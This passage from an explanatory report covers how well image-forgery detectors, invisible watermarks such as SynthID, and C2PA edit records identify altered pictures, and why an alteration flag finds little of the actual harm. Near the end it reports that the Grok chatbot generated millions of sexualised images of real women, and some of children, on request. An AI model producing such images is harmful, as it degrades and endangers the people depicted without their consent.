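The trace could partly be SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to Nano-Banana's output. When Nguyen and colleagues halved the width and height of the pictures, TruFor's score on the undone edits fell from 82.4 to 57.3. A watermark designed to survive ordinary processing should not fade so easily. But MVSS-Net still scored 97.7, so it may have been detecting a watermark or a more durable trace of another kind. The researchers separately fine-tuned TruFor on Qwen-Image-Edit edits that had no watermark, and it again learned a trace that extended beyond the edited region. An editing model can therefore leave a trace across a whole picture without a watermark.

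The researchers also tried to correct this behavior by training their own detector on 3,000 extra pairs, with the full edit labeled "edited" and the undone version labeled "authentic". Its AUC on undone edits barely changed, from 69.9 to 69.1. Its AUC on Qwen-Image-Edit improved slightly, from 66.9 to 70.1, though they ran this experiment only once.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found a similar weakness with inpainting, in which an AI model fills in a selected area. Common inpainting models encode and rebuild the whole picture, which leaves faint artefacts even outside the selected area. Two networks trained on ordinary inpainting exceeded 97 per cent accuracy. When the test images lacked these whole-picture artefacts, the best network trained on ordinary inpainting reached only 60.3 per cent. Networks trained on images without the artefacts adapted better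 to the opposite change, and one reached 74.5 per cent on ordinary inpainting. Choosing training images carefully can therefore reduce the problem, though it lowers headline accuracy somewhat.

Unfamiliar editing methods make it harder to locate the changed region, as well as to judge whether an image was altered. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) tested several localisation models on edits by tools absent from their training, and all performed substantially worse. Edits by the BAGEL model were consistently the hardest to locate.

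### Which kinds of forgery carry over

Forgers also cut, paste and erase without an instruction-based editor. Dou and colleagues designed GIFTBench to find out which differences between training and test forgeries make a detector fail. It contains 115,013 altered images with masks, labelled along four axes:

| Axis | Groups |
|---|---|
| How someone made the forgery | Splicing (pasting from another photograph), copy-move (duplicating part of the same one), removal, AI editing |
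| What it altered | A whole object, part of an object, the background |
| What the edit did | Add, remove or replace content |
| How edits combine | A single edit, a single edit with its edges reworked by AI, two to four edits together |

The main measure is the pixel F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked pixels that were altered with the share of altered pixels that the detector marked. If a forger alters 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 500, 400 of them correctly, the first share is 0.8, the second is 0.4, and the F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53.

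Dou and colleagues trained TruFor on each kind of forgery in turn and tested it on all four, with these F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on splicing | Copy-move | Removal | AI editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 0.902 | 0.573 | 0.418 | 0.487 |
| Copy-move | 0.587 | 0.863 | 0.339 | 0.226 |
| Removal | 0.453 | 0.526 | 0.759 | 0.406 |
| AI editing | 0.520 | 0.386 | 0.338 | 0.851 |

TruFor scored much higher on the kind of forgery it was trained on than on other kinds. It transferred better from removal to copy-move than the reverse, scoring 0.526 on copy-move when trained on removal but only 0.339 on removal when trained on copy-move.

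Most of the errors on unfamiliar kinds of edits were misses. But Dou and colleagues counted errors only within altered images, so the small number of wrongly marked pixels doesn't show how often the same detectors would flag an authentic photograph as altered.

TruFor's scores also depended on which part of the picture was edited and how many edits it contained. When trained on altered backgrounds, it scored 0.901 on backgrounds but 0.432 on objects. Training on objects generalized better, with scores of 0.716 on objects and 0.713 on backgrounds. When trained on single edits, it scored 0.817 on single edits but 0.670 on matching pictures with two to four edits.

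Removals deserve particular attention because they can hide a hazard, as in the fire-safety photograph with the two parked vehicles. A TruFor detector trained on additions scored 0.886 on additions and 0.508 on removals. Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness even with an editor their detector had seen in training. The detector caught 70.0 per cent of added objects but only 38.7 per cent of removed ones, the lowest rate for any type of edit. A successful removal may leave only plausible background, with no new object for the detector to examine.

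These comparisons show where a detector fails more reliably than they show why. Dou and colleagues caution that they don't isolate a single cause, because the groups differ in more than their labels. Background edits, for example, also tend to be larger and have softer boundaries.

### Does broader training answer the objection?

The obvious reply to all this is to train detectors on more kinds of editing. Dou and colleagues tested it by training TruFor on the whole of GIFTBench and comparing it with a TruFor trained on CASIA v2, an older collection of manual forgeries. They then ran both versions on twelve other collections. The pixel F1 scores were:

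| Test collection | Trained on CASIA v2 | Trained on GIFTBench |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 | 0.721 | 0.642 |
| NIST16 | 0.321 | 0.164 |
| IMD2020 | 0.323 | 0.490 |
| Coverage | 0.424 | 0.344 |
| Columbia | 0.865 | 0.801 |
| MISD | 0.756 | 0.763 |
| AutoSplice | 0.320 | 0.917 |
| CocoGlide | 0.204 | 0.603 |
| BR-Gen | 0.085 | 0.574 |
| DDL | 0.486 | 0.533 |
| T-IC13 | 0.364 | 0.527 |
| OSTF | 0.230 | 0.368 |
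| Average | 0.425 | 0.561 |

The average score rose by about a third, and some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar editing tools. The score on AutoSplice nearly tripled, even though its forgeries come from DALL-E 2, which Dou and colleagues do not list among GIFTBench's editors.

But AutoSplice, CocoGlide and BR-Gen, the three collections of AI edits to general scenes, account for about nine-tenths of the total gain. Across the other nine collections, the average rose only from 0.499 to 0.515, and the score fell on four of them. Broader training mainly helped TruFor with a kind of forgery that GIFTBench includes and CASIA v2 lacks. GIFTBench also has about twenty times as many altered training images as CASIA v2, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from more variety and how much from more images.

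Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *ManipShield*, produced about 455,000 edited images with 25 AI editing models and kept four of the models out of training: FLUX Kontext, Nano-Banana, GPT-Image and Seedream 4. Their detector, also called ManipShield and built on a vision-language model, was about 97 per cent accurate on the editors used in training and between 81 and 83 per cent accurate on the other four. That is still far better than guessing, but the error rate was about six times as high. The accuracy of MVSS-Net, another detector trained on the same images, fell from between 83 and 88 per cent to between 56 and 65 per cent.

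Accuracy doesn't show whether ManipShield's extra errors were edited images it missed or unedited images it flagged. The paper also gives F1 scores of about 94 per cent for the unfamiliar editors, but these cannot come from the same images as the accuracies, because a detector with 81 per cent accuracy cannot have an F1 above about 90 per cent for finding edited images. The accuracies are therefore best read as a rough guide.

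Xu and colleagues also measured how much it helps to train on more varied editors. When they trained ManipShield on editors built on a single family of models, its accuracy on the four unfamiliar editors ranged from 62.7 to 76.6 per cent, depending on the family. With all the families together, it reached 81.5 per cent. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, hardly benefited, scoring between 58.8 and 63.5 per cent with one family and 62.1 per cent with all of them. Varied training data seems to help only if the detector can find something the editors have in common.

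Some detectors for fully generated images now appear to work well on generators they were not trained on. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that detectors built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, tend to rely on what a picture shows, such as whose face is in it, when the traces of forgery are faint. Their own CLIP-based detector estimates which part of CLIP's internal description of an image concerns its content and subtracts some of it. After training on fake images from a single generator, ProGAN, the detector averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy on a benchmark with many other generators, though most of these are older models.

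*Reading, Not Adapting* (2026) describes a detector that was also trained on one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and averaged 91.2 per cent over eight groups of tests. It scored 84.1 per cent on one group where the best rival scored 55.7, and at least 90 per cent on all three collections of images from uncontrolled sources. These results are strong evidence against a general claim that detectors fail on new generators.

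Both tests mainly concern pictures that a model generated from scratch or, in the work by Shuai and colleagues, swapped faces, so they don't settle whether the detectors work on edited photographs. The evidence so far on whether such detectors carry over to edits is discouraging. Xu and colleagues tested AIDE, an earlier detector for fully generated images, on Nano-Banana edits. It was 63 per cent accurate as released and 73 per cent accurate after training on the other editors in their study. Nobody has yet tested the two newer detectors in a comparable way.

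*Simple Domain Generalization for Strong Pixel-Level Image Tampering Detection in Modern VLMs* (2026) reports strong results on four newer editors that were absent from its detector's training data, which consisted of 73,000 images altered with Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5. However, one of the four, Gemini 3.1, belongs to the same family as a training editor. The researchers also chose Qwen-Image partly because training on it transferred best to other generators. If that comparison included the four test editors, the test was not fully blind. Even so, the result suggests that, with well-chosen training data, a detector trained on some recent editors may work on others.

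Nguyen and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in a small experiment of the same kind. They added 1,355 edits by seven other editors, each with its source photograph, to their own detector's training data, and trained a control copy with the same number of extra Nano-Banana pairs instead. On one group of editors absent from both training sets, the AUC was 62.7 with the varied pairs and 59.1 with the control. This small improvement came with many more false alarms. The detector trained on the varied pairs flagged 39 per cent of the authentic photographs in that group, compared with 6 per cent for the version without any added pairs. A larger and more varied training set could do better, but the main effect of this one was that the detector missed fewer edits and wrongly flagged more authentic photographs.

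Downloadable detectors fall short of the best research results. *VendorBench-100* (2026) tested 24 of them and attributes their poor scores to generators that most of them were not trained on.

Broader training helps detectors catch more kinds of edits, but there are still kinds they miss, at least in edited photographs. To answer the objection, a detector would have to perform nearly as well on editors released after its training as on familiar ones, at a cut-off fixed in advance and with matched files. Some results for fully generated images come close to this, but ManipShield, which dropped from 97 to about 81 per cent, does not. It is also unclear whether the broadly trained detectors respond to changes in a scene or to traces that many AI tools share, since a trace test is needed to distinguish the two. All these results come from ordinary edits, and scores would probably be lower against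 someone trying to avoid detection.

Regular retraining is still worthwhile, and it can take fairly little data and computing time. Nguyen and colleagues retrained TruFor on only 450 Qwen-Image-Edit edits and their source photographs, and it reached an AUC of 80.4 on new edits by that editor. Each edit took about three minutes to make on a single graphics card, so a team could produce the set in about a day. But this version of TruFor scored only 55.6 on Nano-Banana edits, so a team would have to keep examples from older editors in the training data too. The team would also have to know that a new editor exists and be able to run it.

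An update to a familiar editor can make a detector miss most edits. The MVSS-Net that scored 100 on Nano-Banana had an AUC of 84.6 on Nano Banana Pro, a later model in the same family, but at its usual cut-off it detected only 18.2 per cent of the edits. It raised no false alarms at that cut-off, so a lower one would probably detect more edits. However, a platform won't have the labelled examples it needs to choose a new cut-off when the editor is released.

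## Reading watermarks and edit records

Forgery detectors look for traces that editing tools leave by accident, so they need retraining for new tools. The company that makes a tool can add evidence deliberately, either by hiding a signal in the pixels (a watermark) or by attaching a signed record of how the file was made and edited (a provenance record). Either is usually better evidence than a forgery detector's score, but many altered pictures have neither.

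### How an invisible watermark works

Google adds SynthID, the watermark mentioned earlier, to the output of all its image models. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe it as a pair of neural networks. After an image model finishes a picture, the encoder changes the pixels very slightly to add the mark. The decoder examines any picture and returns a score for whether the mark is there. Training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise the average of

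ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture, τ is a random distortion such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The label +1 means marked and −1 means unmarked. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition keeps *d*, the visible difference between the marked and unmarked versions, below a limit ε. A higher limit would make the mark more robust to distortion but easier to see.

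The system decides whether a picture is marked by comparing its score with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. Suppose 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the one being checked. Gowal and colleagues' formula gives (4 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. If the target false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, or 0.001, the picture counts as marked because 0.0005 is below the target. A similar comparison with marked pictures lets the system leave borderline cases undecided.

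The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can put the same mark on the output of each new model. The decoder doesn't have to learn what each new model's output looks like, whereas the MVSS-Net trained on Nano-Banana missed most edits made by Nano-Banana's successor.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday distortion. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it detected 99.98 per cent of marked pictures when the strength of each distortion was random, and 99.72 per cent at the strongest settings. The best rival detected 90.62 and 83.37 per cent under the same conditions. These figures don't cover deliberate attacks. An attacker can redraw a picture with another AI model to remove the mark, or try to add a false mark to a genuine photograph to discredit it. The researchers consider perfect security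 impossible and aim to make such attacks difficult and expensive.

The SynthID watermark has already helped fact-checkers. In July 2026, a picture circulated that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark in the picture even though people had shared it as screenshots.

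Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal, on pictures from its Muse Image model. Meta said on its website that its detection tool could identify these pictures even after cropping. Reuters tested this claim on 40 Muse Image pictures, as Vyas and Davis (2026) report in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55 per cent) after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size.

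The test used so few pictures that the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be from 40 to 70 per cent. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. The test doesn't show how the tool handles lighter crops, but cutting away half a picture takes seconds and can leave the misleading part intact. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at UC Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90 per cent of cases would be "a great leap from 0". That is a good argument for watermarking, provided nobody assumes a picture is authentic because no mark was detected.

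### How a signed edit record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for provenance records, which companies usually call Content Credentials. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera creates a record of the capture. If the photographer then crops and brightens the picture in a program that also supports the standard, the program adds those edits to the record.

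Each of them also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Someone checking the picture can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, and recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, because a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a printed fake.

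A C2PA record can contain far more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024 and added SynthID watermarks in May 2026 so that some evidence would remain if the record was lost.

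| What someone does | Watermark | C2PA record |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the picture in another format | Usually survives | May be lost or broken |
| Takes a screenshot of it | Usually survives | Lost |
| Crops it heavily | May be lost | Survives if the program updates and signs it |
| Makes it with a tool that uses neither | Never there | Never there |
| Posts a genuine photo with a false caption | Normally none | May be present and valid |

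An invalid edit record doesn't prove deception. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini chatbot, explains that a record becomes invalid if someone changes the file without updating the record. But Gemini can also reject a record because it uses an old version of the C2PA standard, comes from a product that isn't on C2PA's approved list, or contains errors caused by a bug.

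### What a missing mark means

In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for SynthID. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, adds that support for Apple is coming. Checking Meta's pictures requires Meta's own tool, which has had less outside testing than the others, according to the broadcasters' association EBU. Google bans bulk checking by software on its site, so a platform couldn't use it to screen every post. However, OpenAI has offered automated access to its own checker since July 2026.

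Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives 1,000 AI-edited pictures and 1,000 unedited ones. Of the edited pictures, 600 come from tools that add a watermark, and 95 per cent of those watermarks survive. A checker that detects every surviving watermark and never flags an unedited picture would find 570 edited pictures. Of the 1,430 pictures without a detected watermark, 430, or 30 per cent, would be edited. An indestructible watermark would lower that share only to 29 per cent. If 900 of the edited pictures came from tools that add a watermark, the share would fall to 13 per cent, even if only 95 per cent of the watermarks survived.

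Getting more tools to mark their output therefore matters more here than making the marks more durable, and laws that require AI content to be marked may help. But people who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark, so harmful edits are probably less likely to be marked than edits in general.

Companies differ on what a missing mark means. OpenAI's checker treats the result as inconclusive when it finds neither a watermark nor a record. Rijo reports that the instructions on Google's site similarly say a clean result doesn't rule out AI. But Google's help page for Gemini says a missing SynthID mark means Google AI did not create or edit the picture. That claim is too strong, because the same page also says that many alterations can make a mark undetectable and that a very small edit might never have had a detectable one.

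### When the checker is wrong

Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. If people treat a positive result as near-proof, a false positive can seriously harm whoever posted the picture.

On 21 October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an investigation of five images that politicians had shared. Google's SynthID detector had reported that all five were "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

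The politicians' denials alone don't prove the pictures were untouched. A politician may not know that an assistant or a phone app used AI on a photograph, and some might have a reason to lie. But Full Fact described the images as apparently real, and Google's decision to change the detector suggests at least some of the results were wrong. We can't tell from five cases how common such errors are without knowing how many real photographs the detector handled correctly.

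Even a very low error rate can affect many people. Google receives about a million verification requests a day across its checking tools, according to Rijo. A checker with the false positive rate from the SynthID-O test would wrongly identify about 1,000 out of a million unmarked pictures as marked. The actual rate for Google's public site could be higher or lower, since its documentation gives no accuracy figures and describes false alarms only as very rare.

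Errors can also arise between the decoder and the user. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of manipulation with Google's AI, but in a third test it reported that Google's AI had not made the image.

In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) identified a fault in Gemini that could produce such contradictions. When a user uploaded two files in one chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for the second. It therefore reported a genuine photograph as watermarked if it followed an AI picture, and an AI picture as unmarked if it followed a genuine photograph. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. A moderator using a chatbot to read a watermark should start a new chat for each file, as Schenk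 recommended, or use a standalone checker.

### The "Made with AI" label

Meta planned to read C2PA records and show the information to users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In May 2024 it began adding the label "Made with AI" to pictures whose files contained standard markers of AI use or whose posters disclosed it. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Some had used an AI tool in Photoshop only to remove a small blemish, and Photoshop had recorded this in the file.

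In those cases the record accurately showed that someone had used an AI tool on the photograph, but the label "Made with AI" wrongly suggested that AI had produced the whole picture. Meta renamed the label "AI info" in July 2024, acknowledging that pictures with minor retouching could contain the same markers as generated ones. That September it moved the label into a menu on pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it in view on generated ones.

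The new arrangement is fairer to photographers, but it sorts pictures by how much AI contributed. If someone uses AI to remove a warning sign from a real photograph, the altered photograph could get the less visible label, while an obviously fanciful generated picture gets the prominent one.

Checkers in 2026 use more careful wording. According to Google's help page, a SynthID mark means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of a picture. If the file has Content Credentials, Gemini can also summarise its composition and edit history and report whether someone used AI. But if only the watermark survives, a generated picture of a crowd and a real photo of a crowd with one face retouched can produce the same result.

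A chatbot can be wrong when it gives a more specific answer. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) used Google's AI to make a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified Grimace as out of place but labelled the photograph of the two men as real. A positive result from Google's public site wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because for still images the site reports only whether a watermark is present.

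### What a complete record would leave out

Suppose every camera and editing program kept records and no record was ever lost. The record for the fire-safety photograph described earlier would show that someone had removed two objects. If a tourist removed two parked cars from a picture of a church, its record would show the same thing. To tell the two cases apart, a moderator would have to find out what each picture was being used to prove.

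The record could make that easier, because C2PA allows a program to include a small copy of the source image, which a moderator seldom has otherwise. Comparing the two versions would show that the missing objects were vehicles. The moderator would still have to work out that a viewer would believe the hazard was gone, because that follows from the scene and the claim made about it, not from the editing operations.

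A complete record would also help with some unaltered photographs. A signed capture date could show that the picture of an undamaged town was taken before the disaster, not after it as the post implied. At present, fact-checkers often have to establish dates in other ways. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* examined a picture that people claimed showed a march on 16 May 2026. The picture contained a SynthID mark, but the mark couldn't show when the picture had first appeared. Full Fact found that people had been sharing it since at least February, which ruled out both the march and a rival claim that it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May.

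A caption can be wrong about more than the date and place. If someone posts a genuine photograph of two men fighting and falsely names one of them as the attacker, viewers will blame the wrong man even if the photograph's edit record is complete, correctly signed and accurate about the day and place.

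## Comparing the verdict with actual harm: harmless edits and harmful originals

Forgery detectors, watermarks and edit records help establish whether someone altered a picture. Their usefulness to a moderator looking for harmful pictures depends on how common harm is among altered pictures and among unaltered ones. These two rates limit how well even a perfect detector can identify harmful pictures.

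### The best a perfect detector could do

Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful pictures that the detector flags. If a detector flags every edited picture and no others, its precision is the share of edited pictures that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful pictures that are edited.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives 1,000,000 pictures, of which 300,000 are edited. Of the edited pictures, 600 are harmful. Another 900 pictures are unedited but harmful because they are presented out of context. The 1,500 harmful pictures make up 0.15 per cent of the total.

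A detector built by Nguyen and colleagues had a true positive rate of 60.1 per cent and a false positive rate of 3.9 per cent on edits by the one editor it was trained on. At those rates, it would flag 180,300 of the edited pictures and 27,300 of the unaltered ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to harm, the flagged pictures would include about 361 of the harmful edits and 35 of the out-of-context images.

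| | Detector with the measured rates | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures flagged | 207,600 | 300,000 |
| Harmful pictures flagged | 396 | 600 |
| Harmful pictures missed | 1,104 | 900 |
| Precision | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| Recall | 26% | 40% |

A perfect detector would flag 204 more harmful pictures, but moderators would have to look through 92,400 more flagged pictures to find them, and precision would barely change. Moderators who checked pictures at random would find harm in 0.15 per cent of them, which isn't much lower than the detector's precision.

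The same result holds for any detector whose mistakes are unrelated to harm. Let *e* be the share of pictures that are edited, *h₁* the share of edited pictures that are harmful and *h₀* the share of unaltered pictures that are harmful. For a detector with true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = (*t* *e* *h₁* + *f* (1 − *e*) *h₀*) / (*t* *e* + *f* (1 − *e*))

This is a weighted average of *h₁* and *h₀*. In the example, *h₁* is 0.2 per cent and *h₀* is about 0.13 per cent (900 out of 700,000), so precision lies between those two values however good or bad the detector is. A perfect detector has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, so its precision is exactly *h₁*.

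The assumption about mistakes could easily be wrong. The detector with the measured rates caught only 38.7 per cent of removed objects. If all 600 harmful edits were removals, it would catch 232 of them instead of 361, and its precision would fall to 0.13 per cent, slightly lower than moderators would achieve by picking pictures at random.

A detector's mistakes could also help it single out harmful images. A detector that missed light retouching but caught large fabrications might have higher precision than a perfect alteration detector, which has to flag both. Developers could aim for this by training a detector to ignore common harmless edits. But they would first have to decide which edits are harmless, so the detector would no longer be testing only for alteration.

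### How common harmless editing is

The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 300,000 edited pictures. If 900,000 of the million pictures were edited and the same 1,500 were harmful, only 0.07 per cent of the pictures flagged by a perfect detector would be harmful, less than half the rate across all million.

Estimates of how many people edit their photographs vary widely with the question asked. In May 2025 Google reported that 210 million of the more than 1.5 billion people who use Google Photos each month edit photos there, or about 14 per cent. PetaPixel's *One Third of 18 to 25-Year-Olds Edit Their Photos for Social Media* (2024) reports that a third of the 778 people surveyed in that age group said they edited photographs of themselves before posting them. The identity-checking company ID Crypt Global commissioned the survey.

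Surveys about filters report much higher numbers. In *The association between use of social media and the development of body dysmorphic disorder and attitudes toward cosmetic surgeries* (2024), 88 per cent of 1,347 selfie-takers had used a filter on their photos, and 42 per cent always did. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (2026) cites a British survey in which about 90 per cent of young women said they filtered or edited photos before posting.

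All of these figures count people, but the calculation depends on the share of pictures that are edited. Someone who brightens one photograph a month counts the same as someone who filters every post. Google's figure also excludes edits made in other apps, and the surveys concentrate on selfies and young people, where editing is probably most common. The share of edited pictures on a large platform could be well above or below 30 per cent.

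The share of pictures that are edited, *e*, limits how much an alteration flag can narrow a search for harmful ones. At best, every harmful picture is edited, and harm is 1/*e* times as common among flagged pictures as in the whole stream. That is 100 times if 1 per cent of pictures are edited, 3.3 times at 30 per cent, and only 1.1 times at 90 per cent. The flag therefore becomes less useful to moderators as editing becomes more common.

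Phone cameras could raise the share further, because a check that counts their built-in generative AI as alteration would flag many pictures that nobody chose to edit. A platform could ignore such processing, but it would need a rule for cases where the phone has changed something important.

The share of edits that do harm is even less certain. Da and colleagues knew of no large central collection of harmful manipulations, and used pictures from Photoshop contests in their research instead. The example's figure of 600 harmful edits could be much too high or much too low, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion. Even with 6,000 harmful edits, 98 per cent of the pictures a perfect detector flagged would be harmless.

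### Misleading pictures that nobody forged

The largest count of how pictures mislead comes from fact-checkers' work. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, had 83 trained raters go through English-language fact checks published up to November 2023, with 135,838 fact checks in the first stage. About 80 per cent of recent false claims depended on an image, a video or audio. Where a claim depended on an image, the raters recorded how the image supported it:

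| Type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context manipulation | The claim gives false details about the picture | Singapore's Marina Bay Sands resort presented as a hotel in Kenya |
| Content manipulation | Someone changed or generated what the picture shows | A shark added to a flooded subway |
| Text-based image | The false claim is written in the image, and the rest of the image doesn't matter to it | A graphic claiming that vitamin B17 destroys cancer cells |

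Context manipulations were the most common type at every point with enough data, and they still made up a majority at the end of 2023. Content manipulations were the least common. Dufour and colleagues also cite an earlier study of COVID-19 misinformation that found many more false contexts than altered pictures. They suggest countering false claims about authentic images by comparing a picture with other copies online, which might automatically reveal a false date or place.

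This is good evidence that forgery is not the main way pictures mislead, at least among claims that fact-checkers choose to examine. It doesn't show that most misleading pictures are unaltered, because in most of the context manipulations someone had written the false claim on the picture itself. For example, a photograph of a celebration might have "riot in progress" written across the top. No viewer would think the words were part of the scene, but adding them changed the pixels, and a forgery detector might flag the change.

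More than half of the context manipulations in the study had added text, so pictures without any must be a minority of its misleading images. If added text counts as editing, the worked example's figure of 900 untouched pictures out of 1,500 is therefore too high. But the number of harmless edited pictures would rise, because it would include every meme and captioned holiday photograph. The flag on the celebration photograph would be correct, but a harmless joke with a caption would get the same flag. Screenshots, collages and captioned pictures together outnumbered plain photographs in the study, so "altered" would often be true for reasons that have little to do with the falsehood.

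*Beyond Credibility*, by Weikmann et al., cites research which found that most visual disinformation available to the public needs no advanced technology such as AI. This supports the emphasis on simple methods, but it doesn't show how many of the images were altered, since many forgeries need only ordinary photo software.

Altered and generated pictures also probably make up a larger share of misleading images now than in 2023, because image generators have improved greatly since then. Raters found almost no AI-generated images in the fact checks until early 2023, but by November these images were nearly as common as either ordinary Photoshop edits or altered writing in a scene. Part of the rise came from fact-checkers paying more attention. Around the time a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, several organisations would often check the same AI image,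 though this duplication soon fell back to normal. Dufour and colleagues removed duplicate images when they counted types, but they could not correct for which images fact-checkers chose to examine.

Private messaging may also differ from the open web. Dufour and colleagues mention a collection of fact-checked pictures shared in public WhatsApp groups before elections in Brazil (2018) and India (2019). The collection does not label the type of manipulation, so it cannot provide a comparable proportion without further work.

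A count of false claims includes harmless ones, such as a picture of a chickadee figurine that people presented as the smallest bird in the world. Fact-checkers probably favour claims that matter, and Dufour and colleagues presume that fact-checkers' choices are at least somewhat in proportion to harm. But their study did not measure how much harm each type of manipulation does. If forged pictures tend to do more harm than miscaptioned ones, a simple count understates the value of finding forgeries.

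### Harm from pictures that everyone knows are fake

The flood of requests for Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, began in late December 2025. Grok answered from its public account, so the altered pictures appeared on X under the chatbot's name.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find pictures of women in a set of 525,000 images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They also report a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online hate and disinformation. AI Forensics provides a third count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized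 Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Source of the estimate | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear or underwear | About 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women | 53% |

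The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Multiplying the two AI Forensics figures gives 43 per cent for women in minimal clothing, close to the 41 per cent from Conger and colleagues. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

Grok had made or altered all 4.4 million images, so a perfect detector would have flagged every one. Perhaps half of the flagged images would have been sexualised, whereas only 0.2 per cent of those flagged in the worked example were harmful. Yet the flag would not have helped anyone find the sexualised images, because all the others would have been flagged too. This is the case where *e* is 1, and a flagged image is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

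Recognising sexual content would help much more than detecting alteration, but it would not be enough either. Interest in Grok's image editing rose sharply after Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, posted a picture it had generated of him in a bikini. That picture could count as sexualised under a broad definition, but Musk had chosen to share it. Strangers also altered photographs of women who had not consented, and neither the pixels nor the subject matter of a picture can show whether the person in it consented.

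Several of these women have described the effect on them. Dawn quotes Samantha Smith, who told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype". She knew the body in the picture was not hers, but said it looked and felt like her. Other users responded to her complaint by asking Grok for more pictures of her.

Daisy Dixon, who teaches philosophy at Cardiff University, told Columbia Gorge News that men first asked Grok to dye her hair or put her in clown makeup. She took these pictures as mockery meant to undermine her authority. Requests for bikinis and provocative poses followed in January, and she became frightened. The harm came from who was asking, how often, and what the pictures were for. The clown makeup edit would usually be harmless, for example as a birthday joke between friends.

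404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* reports that harassers used Grok-generated nudes of Kylie Brewer on an account in her name on OnlyFans, a site where people often sell sexual pictures of themselves. Strangers wrote to ask her whether the account was hers. Evidence that the pictures were fake would have helped her answer them, but it would have done little about the original harm, which didn't depend on anyone being fooled. British law already requires platforms to remove illegal intimate images swiftly once someone reports them, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026).

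### Influence that survives a correct warning

Detection is supposed to protect viewers by letting platforms warn them that something is fake. Psychologists have tested such warnings with videos and found that they worked only in part. A correct verdict can therefore leave some of the harm from deception, because viewers may not ignore the fake completely.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, participants watched a man introduced as John Carter, a fictional local official, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had swapped another actor's face into the video. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot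 machine noise covered the incriminating words.

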